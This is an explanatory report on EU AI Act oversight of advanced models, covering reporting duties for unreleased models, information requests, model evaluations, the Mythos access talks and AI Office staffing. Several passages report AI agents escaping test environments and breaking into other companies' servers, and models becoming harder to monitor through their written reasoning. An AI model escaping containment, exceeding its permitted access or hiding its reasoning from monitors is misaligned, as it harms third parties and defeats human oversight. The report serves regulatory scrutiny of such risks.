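Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, and the model escapes during a test with new tools and damages another company's servers. The company that sells the model must report the incident if the damage is serious, and the AI Office can use all its powers over the model. The company might object that it had removed the model's usual safeguards for the test, so the version that escaped was never on the market. The Commission would reject that argument because it treats all versions that a company develops from one pre-training run as the same model. Otherwise, a company could avoid its duties by changing the model slightly before each test.

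The same principle applies if the unreleased successor is an old model with more training. The Commission doesn't consider it a new model just because it has a new name. The readings differ most when the company has started a new pre-training run for the successor.

On the lifecycle reading, the company must then assess the new model's risks, protect it from theft and report any serious incident, all before release. The AI Office could also ask for the model's test results. On the market reading, the Office would know from the notification that the model existed, but would have to wait until release for the other information. A break-in during a test could still violate other EU laws, since Article 2(8) requires research to comply with them, but the company wouldn't have to report it to the AI Office.

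The Office could learn a little from the Model Report for the older model, in which companies that have signed the Code of Practice must describe how they intend to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Signatories have also promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. These commitments cover the period before release, but Meta and the Chinese developers haven't made them.

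Even on the lifecycle reading, the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall an unreleased model could at most prevent a European launch, while the company kept using the model at home. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

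Suppose a company decides its new model is too valuable to sell and uses it only for research. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for the company's commercial products might meet the first test, but one that only explores ideas for models several years away might not, even if it is more dangerous.

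The Commission's published answers suggest that a company has duties for a systemic-risk model whether or not it has released the model. But the answers only rule out an exception to those duties. They don't show that the company has placed an unreleased model on the EU market, and if placing a model on the market requires releasing it, the company hasn't done so.

If the developer sells the model only outside the EU, another business may still build it into a product and sell that in the EU. The Commission would then treat the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU. If the developer has ruled this out, the business that brought the model to the EU becomes the provider, although it probably knows much less about the model's training and test results.

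If nobody places the model on the EU market, neither reading helps the AI Office. Even if a model's lifecycle begins with training, the model must still reach that market for the powers to apply. An agent running on such a model in Texas could attack a European power company, and the Office might have no right to ask the model's developer any questions about it.

### What would settle it

The Commission could quickly remove some of the doubt by updating its guidelines, which it has promised to review as needed. It could say whether a company must report an unreleased model that breaks out of a test, and when internal research counts as placing a model on the market. It should also correct its *Scope and objectives* page or explain how the exemption there fits with duties that start at pre-training.

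Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer, and it needs a dispute to rule on. A dispute could arise if the Commission fined a company for refusing to answer questions about an unreleased model. According to Constantin, the Commission has already asked providers whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. If the companies answer, as they have good reason to, the Court may not get a case for years.

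An amendment would need approval from Parliament and the Council, so it would take longer than new guidelines, but it could go further. The EU could follow California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most capable models. It could also go beyond SB 53 by requiring any company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe to report on its other models of that class, including those it keeps for itself or sells only abroad.

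## What documents can the AI Office demand, and what has it asked for?

Long before a systemic-risk model reaches the public, the company building it has documents setting out training plans, test results and arguments about whether the model is safe to release. Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice send some of these documents to the AI Office unprompted. For anything else, the Office can ask informally, or the Commission can demand documents and answers from the provider under Article 91 of the AI Act.

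Documents that the AI Office receives without asking have a big advantage for early warning over answers to its requests, which rarely go beyond the question. Officials can learn from them about a danger they had not thought of.

### What stays in the provider's files

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They don't have to send it to the AI Office, but they must have it ready in case the Office asks. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which for any general-purpose model includes:

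- the tasks the model is meant for, its release date and its licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- how the company trained it, and the reasons for the main design choices
- where the training data came from and how the company selected it
- the computation, time and energy that training took

Officials can compare the energy figure with the compute estimate in the provider's notification.

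The provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe in detail how it evaluated the model and what it found. If it carried out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, it must describe that too. This part of the file is the most likely to contain a warning.

Under the Code's transparency chapter, a signatory completes this documentation by the time it releases the model and keeps old versions for ten years after release. After an accident, the old versions would help the Office establish what the company knew at the time. The documentation is less useful before an accident, because a company that gets a request during training may have written only part of it.

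### What signatories send unprompted

Companies that have signed the safety and security chapter send the AI Office a company-wide Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report for each systemic-risk model.

The Framework explains how the company manages systemic risk. It divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and lists the safeguards the company will need once a model reaches each tier. It also describes when during development the company will run extra, lighter tests.

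The company must also write down who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements might have shortened OpenAI's weeks of silence about the German website DseWiki.

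The most useful part of the Framework for early warning is a required forecast of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. For example, it might tell the Office that it expects to have a model within six to twelve months that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, but even a poor one gives officials a reason to prepare before the model exists.

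The Model Report is the company's case for releasing a particular model. The company must explain why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It must include its test results and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves. It must also attach any available reports from independent outside evaluators and describe developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

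| Document | Who prepares it | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | When it asks |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the safety and security chapter | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model Report | The same signatories | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts a delay |
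| Updated Model Report | The same signatories | At least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions |

A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It can deliver the Model Report late only if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends a shorter version, with its reasons for going ahead. It must also update the report outside the six-month cycle if something seriously undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable.

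Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission of its first systemic-risk model on 1 March and releases it on 1 September. The Office receives the Framework by early April, almost five months before the release, but may not get the Model Report until release day. If the company's second model requires no changes to the Framework, the Office could receive nothing between the notification and the release unless it asked.

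The Code lets a company release a model before the Office has read its Model Report. If the tests reveal a serious problem that the company has decided to accept, officials may not learn of it until the model is released. Requiring the report one month before release would give the Office much better early warning. The main drawback is that companies often keep testing until the last few days, so an early report would be incomplete, but an incomplete draft would still be better than nothing.

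Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta and DeepSeek, haven't promised to send either document, so the Office has to ask for their test results.

### How a formal request works

Article 91 sets out a short procedure:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step is optional for the Office, and the provider can't insist on it.
2. The Commission sends the request. It can ask for the documents that the provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.
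3. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article doesn't say how long the deadline should be.
4. The provider or its representative must supply the information. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they say.

The Commission's requests under Article 91 must be for assessing a provider's compliance, so it can't use them to survey AI in general. In practice, this limit matters little for systemic-risk models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so almost any question about a dangerous ability bears on whether they have done so.

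Article 91 lets the Commission compel only providers to answer its requests. The outside laboratory that was testing Google's Gemini during the model's break-ins could help voluntarily, but it wouldn't have to.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives a false or incomplete answer. Suppose the Office asks how often a company's agents have left their test environments, and the company lists three cases although it knows of five. The Commission could fine the company for the omission even if none of the five was a serious incident. A formal request can therefore partly make up for the weakness of the incident reporting rules, because a provider with no duty to report a near miss has to disclose it if the Commission asks about it.

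If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company if it still doesn't reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same pattern exists in EU competition law, where the Commission usually starts with a "simple" request and can follow it with a binding decision. The AI Act doesn't mention a second request, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request without saying it has to be the second.

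The Scientific Panel can also ask the AI Office to request information from a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that one member acts as rapporteur and needs the authorisation of at least a third of the panel, which would be 20 people if all 60 seats were filled. The panel must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the Office can still refuse. Under the panel's procedural rules, reproduced in SpringLex's *Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), the panel can also ask for access to the provider's answers, with due regard for trade secrets.

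Outside experts may think of questions that officials would miss, so this route could be valuable for early warning. But the support of a third of the panel is a lot to require for what could be a one-paragraph question, especially since the Office makes the final decision.

### Dialogue before demands

The AI Office gets much of its information without using Article 91, through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. These are separate from the structured dialogue that may come before an Article 91 request, and no article of the Act governs them. The European Commission planned, if anything, to intensify them after August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative.

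The dialogues also affect who receives a formal request, so a company that talks openly may avoid one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in August that the Commission hadn't sent its security questions to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

That is a sensible incentive for an office with few people. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

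A company could take part in many dialogues with the Office and still leave out the one result that mattered, without risking a fine. It would be safer for the Office to use the dialogues to learn what to ask, then put the most important questions in a formal request to every provider of a systemic-risk model, including the cooperative ones.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggested.

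News reports differ on which companies received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. By that account, every company might have received the same questions. Euractiv reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

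Euractiv's account is more likely to be right, because it comes from an interview with Virkkunen and fits Mätzler's report from the providers' side that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The spokesman may have been describing all the requests together. It is unclear whether the most advanced developers are among the 30 or in addition to them, and whether the questions to the larger group went beyond copyright.

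| When | Who received the questions | What they were about |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models |
| 24 August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| Autumn | OpenAI and Anthropic | Escapes from test environments, effects in the EU, changes in practice, and models that are harder to monitor |

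The copyright requests went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. They add little to early warning, but they show the Office moving from informal contact to formal demands when a company doesn't cooperate.

The Commission's safety requests covered three subjects. The first was how companies secure their computers and buildings. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main concern was to stop people "or the AI" from stealing the model. The second subject was how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The third was how they monitor the use of a model after release.

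These questions help a regulator judge whether a company would notice a danger. If a company gives outside evaluators two days with a model and ignores their advice, its Model Report deserves less trust. But the answers describe the company's procedures more than the model's abilities. A company with strong security and a generous policy on outside testing could still have a model that can help someone cause an epidemic.

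The Commission didn't name any recipients at first. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin.

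The main Chinese developers haven't signed the Code, so if the Chinese companies received the safety questions, their answers could give the Office its first detailed account of how they handle dangerous abilities. But Inside IT doesn't specify whether they had to answer questions about safety or only about copyright, and the Commission hasn't published any replies.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

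The autumn questions were about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October.

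Members of the Scientific Panel helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, they had held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts told Virkkunen they were worried that many incidents might go unreported.

The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

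The first of these questions is probably the best the Office has asked, because the companies have to list all the escapes, including those they didn't consider serious enough to report. Officials would learn more about the next large escape from a list of 20 small ones than from a full account of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Commission has named only these two companies as recipients of the question. If it had sent Google the same question in October, with a short deadline, Google would have had to disclose the Gemini break-ins weeks before the public heard about them, or risk a fine.

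The question about effects in the EU also has a legal purpose. An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Bot Mutiny reproduces the remarks). The Commission needs evidence that the escapes reached Europe to take the case further on that basis.

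That position would be bad for early warning, because the Office couldn't use its powers until a model had reached the market or escaped, even if the company's tests had already shown that the model was dangerous. It also fits poorly with the Commission's statement that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of pre-training. The official may have meant only that the Commission wouldn't fine companies over what happens inside a test, but could still ask questions about it.

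According to Uuk's summary of an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. If a model can solve a hard problem without writing down its steps, developers lose some of that evidence.

This question comes closest to early warning, because it concerns a trend that could make many future dangers harder to detect. But the Code already requires signatories to report such changes in their Model Reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Either their reports left this out or gave too little detail to satisfy the Office. The published accounts don't mention a question about self-improving AI, although the Scientific Panel had discussed it at the same meeting.

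By 6 December the Commission had received replies from both companies and was still assessing them. A spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", although some news outlets had been calling this an investigation since October. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. They also thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, which would give the Commission a case that doesn't depend on whether a break-in was a serious incident.

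The Office did not have its answers, and time to study them, until more than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Although that is quick for a legal inquiry, it is slow for a warning about models that companies replace every few months.

### What the answers can reveal in advance

A request for information can uncover a danger early if someone at the company has already noticed it. If a provider's testers found in March that an unreleased model could hack into power stations, and the Commission asked in April for all the provider's cybersecurity test results, officials could learn of the danger months before criminals did. This assumes the Act covers the model before release, which lawyers dispute.

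Requests work less well when the company hasn't looked for problems itself. OpenAI may not have noticed in May that its agents were misusing other people's websites. Asking a company about every escape at least gives it a reason to search its records again, because it could be fined for a careless answer. But if it never recorded what its agents did, even an honest search won't find much.

Companies can also change what they write once they know a regulator may read it. An engineer who would have written "this is frightening" might instead write "further evaluation is recommended", or discuss the problem by phone. Test results are harder to soften than the comments on them, so the Office should ask for complete results and samples of what the model did, as well as summaries.

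Deciding what to ask is harder. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were currently concentrated mainly in cybersecurity, and mentioned biological weapons as a possible future danger, according to Inside IT. The questions the Commission has described publicly reflect that view, and most concern security or escapes that had already been in the news. If the next serious danger is biological, a company could answer all these questions truthfully and completely without mentioning that danger.

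It would help if the Commission asked every provider of a systemic-risk model an open-ended question, such as what was the most worrying result its testers had found in the past three months, on any subject. Because "worrying" is vague, it would be difficult to fine a provider for failing to choose the most worrying result, but much easier to fine one that claimed to have found nothing when its own files showed otherwise.

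Documents alone may not show whether a provider's answers are true. The Future Society and other organisations complained in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Office can already check some claims by comparing a company's reply with its notification, its Model Report and its earlier answers. This might expose inconsistencies, but if the company has given the same false account throughout, officials would have to examine the model themselves.

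## Can the AI Office test a model itself?

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself, even if the company that made it objects. A test can expose a false claim in the company's documents or reveal a danger the company never looked for. By early December 2026, the Office did not appear to have opened a formal evaluation of any model.

### Two grounds for testing

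According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act if the information the Office obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel.

The power to investigate systemic risks is more useful for early warning because the Office doesn't first need to suspect the company of breaking the law or ask it for documents. The words "in particular" mean it doesn't have to wait for an alert either.

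The AI Office has less freedom to test a model that falls below the compute threshold. Until the Commission designates such a model as having systemic risk, its provider can argue that the Office may test it only to check compliance, and only after asking for documents and finding them inadequate. But the Commission might need the test results to justify the designation.

An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

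1. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. It can skip this step.
2. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission decides whether to appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf.
4. The Commission requests access to the model. It must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.
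5. The provider gives access, and the testing begins.

The Board doesn't have to agree to the evaluation, but waiting to consult it at a regular meeting could take more than three months. It met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 doesn't mention a meeting, so the Office could presumably consult the Board in writing when a case is urgent.

A provider can be fined just for blocking an evaluation, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini explains in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article also reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the EU, but this is true only if the Act covers unreleased models, which lawyers dispute.

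### What counts as access

The Act left the details of evaluations to implementing rules, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. They entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific than the Act about what the Commission can ask for:

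- access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send prompts to the model and receive its answers
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers are using it

The testers can have as much access as the provider's own employees, or more. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would find it hard to justify demanding the model's weights to check a minor detail in the documentation.

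Article 92 itself names only APIs and source code. A language model's source code reveals little about what the model can do, because training stores its abilities in the weights. Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", which seems broad enough to cover weights, even if a provider might object that the rules go further than the Act.

In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on a draft of these rules. It noted that outside evaluators usually get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send prompts to a model but can't examine its weights or internal calculations. It warned that this makes evaluations less rigorous and gives others less reason to trust the findings.

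Access to the weights matters most when testing for dangerous abilities. If a company has trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens, a tester with black-box access may see only refusals. A tester with the weights can train the refusals away and find out what information the model can provide. A criminal who stole the weights could do the same, so the Office needs the results of this second test to judge how bad a theft would be.

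The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the test questions in the logs, it could train its next model to do well on them. But switching off logging also makes it harder for the provider to notice that someone has stolen a tester's password.

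A provider can obstruct a test without refusing it, and the rules address some of the ways it could do so. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, which matters because an AI agent may take thousands of steps to finish one task. The provider must also remove technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The provider can ask for a later deadline if it gives its reasons before the original one expires, but the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

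These rules are strong on paper because they entitle the Commission to more access than outside evaluators normally get and let it decide how much access an evaluation needs. But they don't oblige it to test anything.

### Who would do the testing

The Commission can find outside experts through an open call, which it can also use to build a standing list for later evaluations. It can hire them under the EU's procurement rules, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The panel is probably the quickest source in an emergency, because its 60 experts need no further selection.

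Under the implementing rules, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is useful because people who test the most advanced models have mostly got their work and access from AI companies. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

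A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to the experts who run it.

The Office is still working out how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be when they assess models under the Code of Practice. It planned an online workshop on this for 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Companies that follow the Code would look for many of the same people as the Commission, so both could increase demand for them.

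The European AI Office has organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, a term that suggests evaluators who work inside a company. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

If evaluators are embedded in the company, the weights never have to leave its computers, which reduces the risk of theft. The evaluators can also work with the newest model and ask its developers what worries them. For early warning, an informal answer could be more useful than a formal reply three months later. The main drawback is that evaluators who spend a year among the company's staff may start to share the staff's point of view.

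Article 92 could support a team that visits to carry out a particular evaluation. It is a weaker basis for a permanent team, because every request for access needs a stated purpose and reasons. The Office's power to enter business premises doesn't apply to models, so a permanent team in San Francisco would need the company's consent, and perhaps the US government's.

Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, has useful experience for this work. The European Commission says his research covers the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means checking, ideally with mathematical proof, that a system always behaves as it should. Nobody can yet do that for a whole language model, so most of the Office's evaluations would have to rely on testing.

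### The Mythos talks

In the spring of 2026, the EU found out how much access to a model it could get without Article 92. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that could discover software flaws on a large scale. A hospital could use it to find and fix flaws in its computer systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. Anthropic therefore limited its release to a small group of organisations, which could test the model through a programme called Project Glasswing.

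The Commission wanted access too. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in May that it had already had "like four or five meetings" with Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the Office's discussions with Anthropic hadn't led to access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around the same time, LaCasse adds, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

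George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI also started contacting member states. LaCasse's headline says OpenAI granted access, but the article describes only an offer and talks about it. A company that wants to look more cooperative than its rival has a good reason to make such an offer, but that reason may disappear once the rival cooperates too.

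Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model.

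This was still only an offer. An ENISA spokesperson said that "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*), and the Commission told Reuters the same day that it welcomed progress on "potential future access".

Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government cited national security and cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's most powerful models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The French AI and Digital Council called the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warned about. It is unclear whether ENISA was already using Mythos by then, or how the suspension affected its access.

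The EU's new action plan in July consisted mostly of recommendations and still relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). At the end of that month, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had been struggling for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a blueprint for structured access.

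The offer of Mythos therefore went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and not to the AI Office, which supervises the model. ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit, so some of what it learned could have reached the AI Office. But an agency that joins a company's programme to find security flaws in European software isn't necessarily free to test how dangerous the model is, or to publish what it finds.

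### What Article 92 would have changed

Regnier said in May that "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the Office's powers started in August. Sioli similarly told members of the Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU.

Article 92 would have strengthened the Commission's position. Instead of a fifth meeting, the Commission could have issued a decision that set a deadline and mentioned a fine. It could also have chosen its own testers and the kind of access they needed, whereas Anthropic set the terms of Project Glasswing.

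But Anthropic could have argued that the Act didn't apply, because Mythos may not have been on the EU market in May. Dubois and Murgia describe the June offer as the first expansion of access beyond the United States and the United Kingdom. The Commission would have answered that a provider's duties start with training. Anthropic's argument would have been weaker after the offer, because giving a model to an EU agency might count as placing it on the market, even for free. That possibility gives a cautious company a reason to keep such a model out of the EU.

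Article 92 also couldn't have overridden a US government order. If US law forbids a company to share a model with foreigners, the Commission can fine the company but can't test the model. The June suspension is the strongest evidence that a legal right of access isn't secure, since the EU could lose access to a model in a day even if the company is willing to cooperate.

Another limit is that Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, but not to use it as a security tool for hospitals and power companies. The talks tended to obscure this because European officials wanted Mythos partly to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacked them. To use Mythos this way, ENISA would still have needed an agreement like the one it was negotiating, even if a good evaluation had shown how capable the model was.

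Some officials thought the lack of access mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already fixing flaws with less advanced models, and that Mythos was not "security's doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said that the EU also had to get the basics right and apply the cybersecurity laws it already had. By June, Reuters described the early fears about Mythos as apparently overstated.

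They have a point about defence, since a hospital with unpatched software is in danger whether or not the Commission has tested Mythos. But for early warning, Mythos was mainly useful as a preview of later models. Sioli told the Parliament that the Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos, and that other models would soon have them too. She knew this without access to the model, largely because Anthropic had publicly described what it could do. By testing it, the Office could have learned which kinds of software were most at risk and how much skill an attacker would need, and warned the people who run that software while few attackers had such a model.

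### Forty people

The Office's published staff numbers look inconsistent because they count different things.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole AI Office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | Its AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates the most advanced models |
| Late September 2026 | About 40 | Its AI safety unit |
| By 2030 | At least 160 | Staff that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models |

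Pisonero Hernández reported the June figures, which Virkkunen gave in a reply to a member of the Parliament. The Next Web reported the figure of 36, and the September figure is from *The New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. All three smaller numbers probably describe the same unit. They could differ because people joined and left, or because only some counts include support staff.

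Pour Demain, a think tank, is asking for 160 people. Christoph explains that this figure covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so it is better compared with the 40 people assigned to that work than with the Office's total staff of 140. That would mean roughly four times as many people, or somewhat less if staff elsewhere in the Office already do part of this work.

More than 30 models were over the compute threshold in May, so the safety unit has little more than one person per model. Its staff also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, write requests for information and study the replies. A serious evaluation of one model for one kind of risk could occupy several of them for weeks, and the Commission has identified at least four kinds of systemic risk.

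Virkkunen added that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise would have helped with Mythos, but it would help less with biological weapons, where the Office would have to rely more on outside experts.

People inside the EU institutions, as well as campaigners, are concerned about the AI Office's resources. According to LaCasse, Politico reported in April that officials in the Office considered it understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources didn't seem to match its tasks. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, is a political ally of the Commission's president. He later said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working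 methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving subject.

More money would help, but it wouldn't quickly produce people who know how to test these models. AI companies compete for them too.

### Checking what companies declare

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published the November open letter about providers' self-declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The letter asks for the capacity to check those declarations and calls on the Commission to follow its requests for information with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk.

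The Commission says it has what it needs. Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit's technical staff, support from ENISA and the new powers, under which requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

Both sides are partly right, because the Commission is describing its powers, while the letter is about their use. The implementing rules give the Commission ample means to check a company's claims about its tests, but those claims stay unverified until it does so. As of early December, the Commission's latest known step was to ask OpenAI and Anthropic more questions.

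The letter isn't independent evidence that the Office is too small, since Pour Demain also made the staffing recommendation. But its argument about self-declarations doesn't depend on the number of staff, because even an office of 160 people would know only what companies chose to tell it if it never tested a model.

The Commission can reasonably answer that it has had these powers for only four months, and that asking for documents first keeps scarce testers free from questions a company could answer in a day. That is a good reason not to evaluate every model, but a weaker one for not having started to evaluate even one, since agents from two of the leading companies had broken into other organisations' computers by July.

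Spot checks would be a practical way to begin. Companies that have signed the Code already send the Office their test results and samples of what their models did. The Office could choose one important claim from each Model Report, such as that a model can't guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and ask outside experts to repeat the test with full access. If companies didn't know which claim the Office would choose, they would have to be careful with all of them.

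The AI Office has a fairly good legal basis for routine spot checks. Its power to check compliance wouldn't support them, because it applies only when the provider's information is insufficient. Its power to investigate systemic risks has no such condition. If a wrong claim about a model could lead to large-scale harm, that seems a good enough reason to check the claim without a specific suspicion, though a provider might object that an "investigation" requires one.

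Repeating a company's tests would still leave some of its most important decisions unexamined. Martino Lena points out that a company has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires it to disclose these as decisions. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeded in 12 of 100 simulated attacks, and that it considers anything below 20 acceptable. The Office could run the same test, get 12 and confirm the report without addressing the more important question of why the limit is 20.

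She proposes a public taxonomy, or standard list, of such choices so that outsiders could see what each company had decided and compare them. Companies could still choose differently. This would cost much less than an evaluation and would help the Office decide which models to test first. It might start with the company whose limit was 20 when everyone else's was 5.

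## Who else can raise the alarm with the AI Office?

The AI Office gets most of its information about a model from the company that made it, which has reasons to play down bad news. Other people can also warn the Office of a danger. The most important are the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel, who can send it a formal warning called a qualified alert. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work for a provider can report it anonymously.

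### What the panel can warn about

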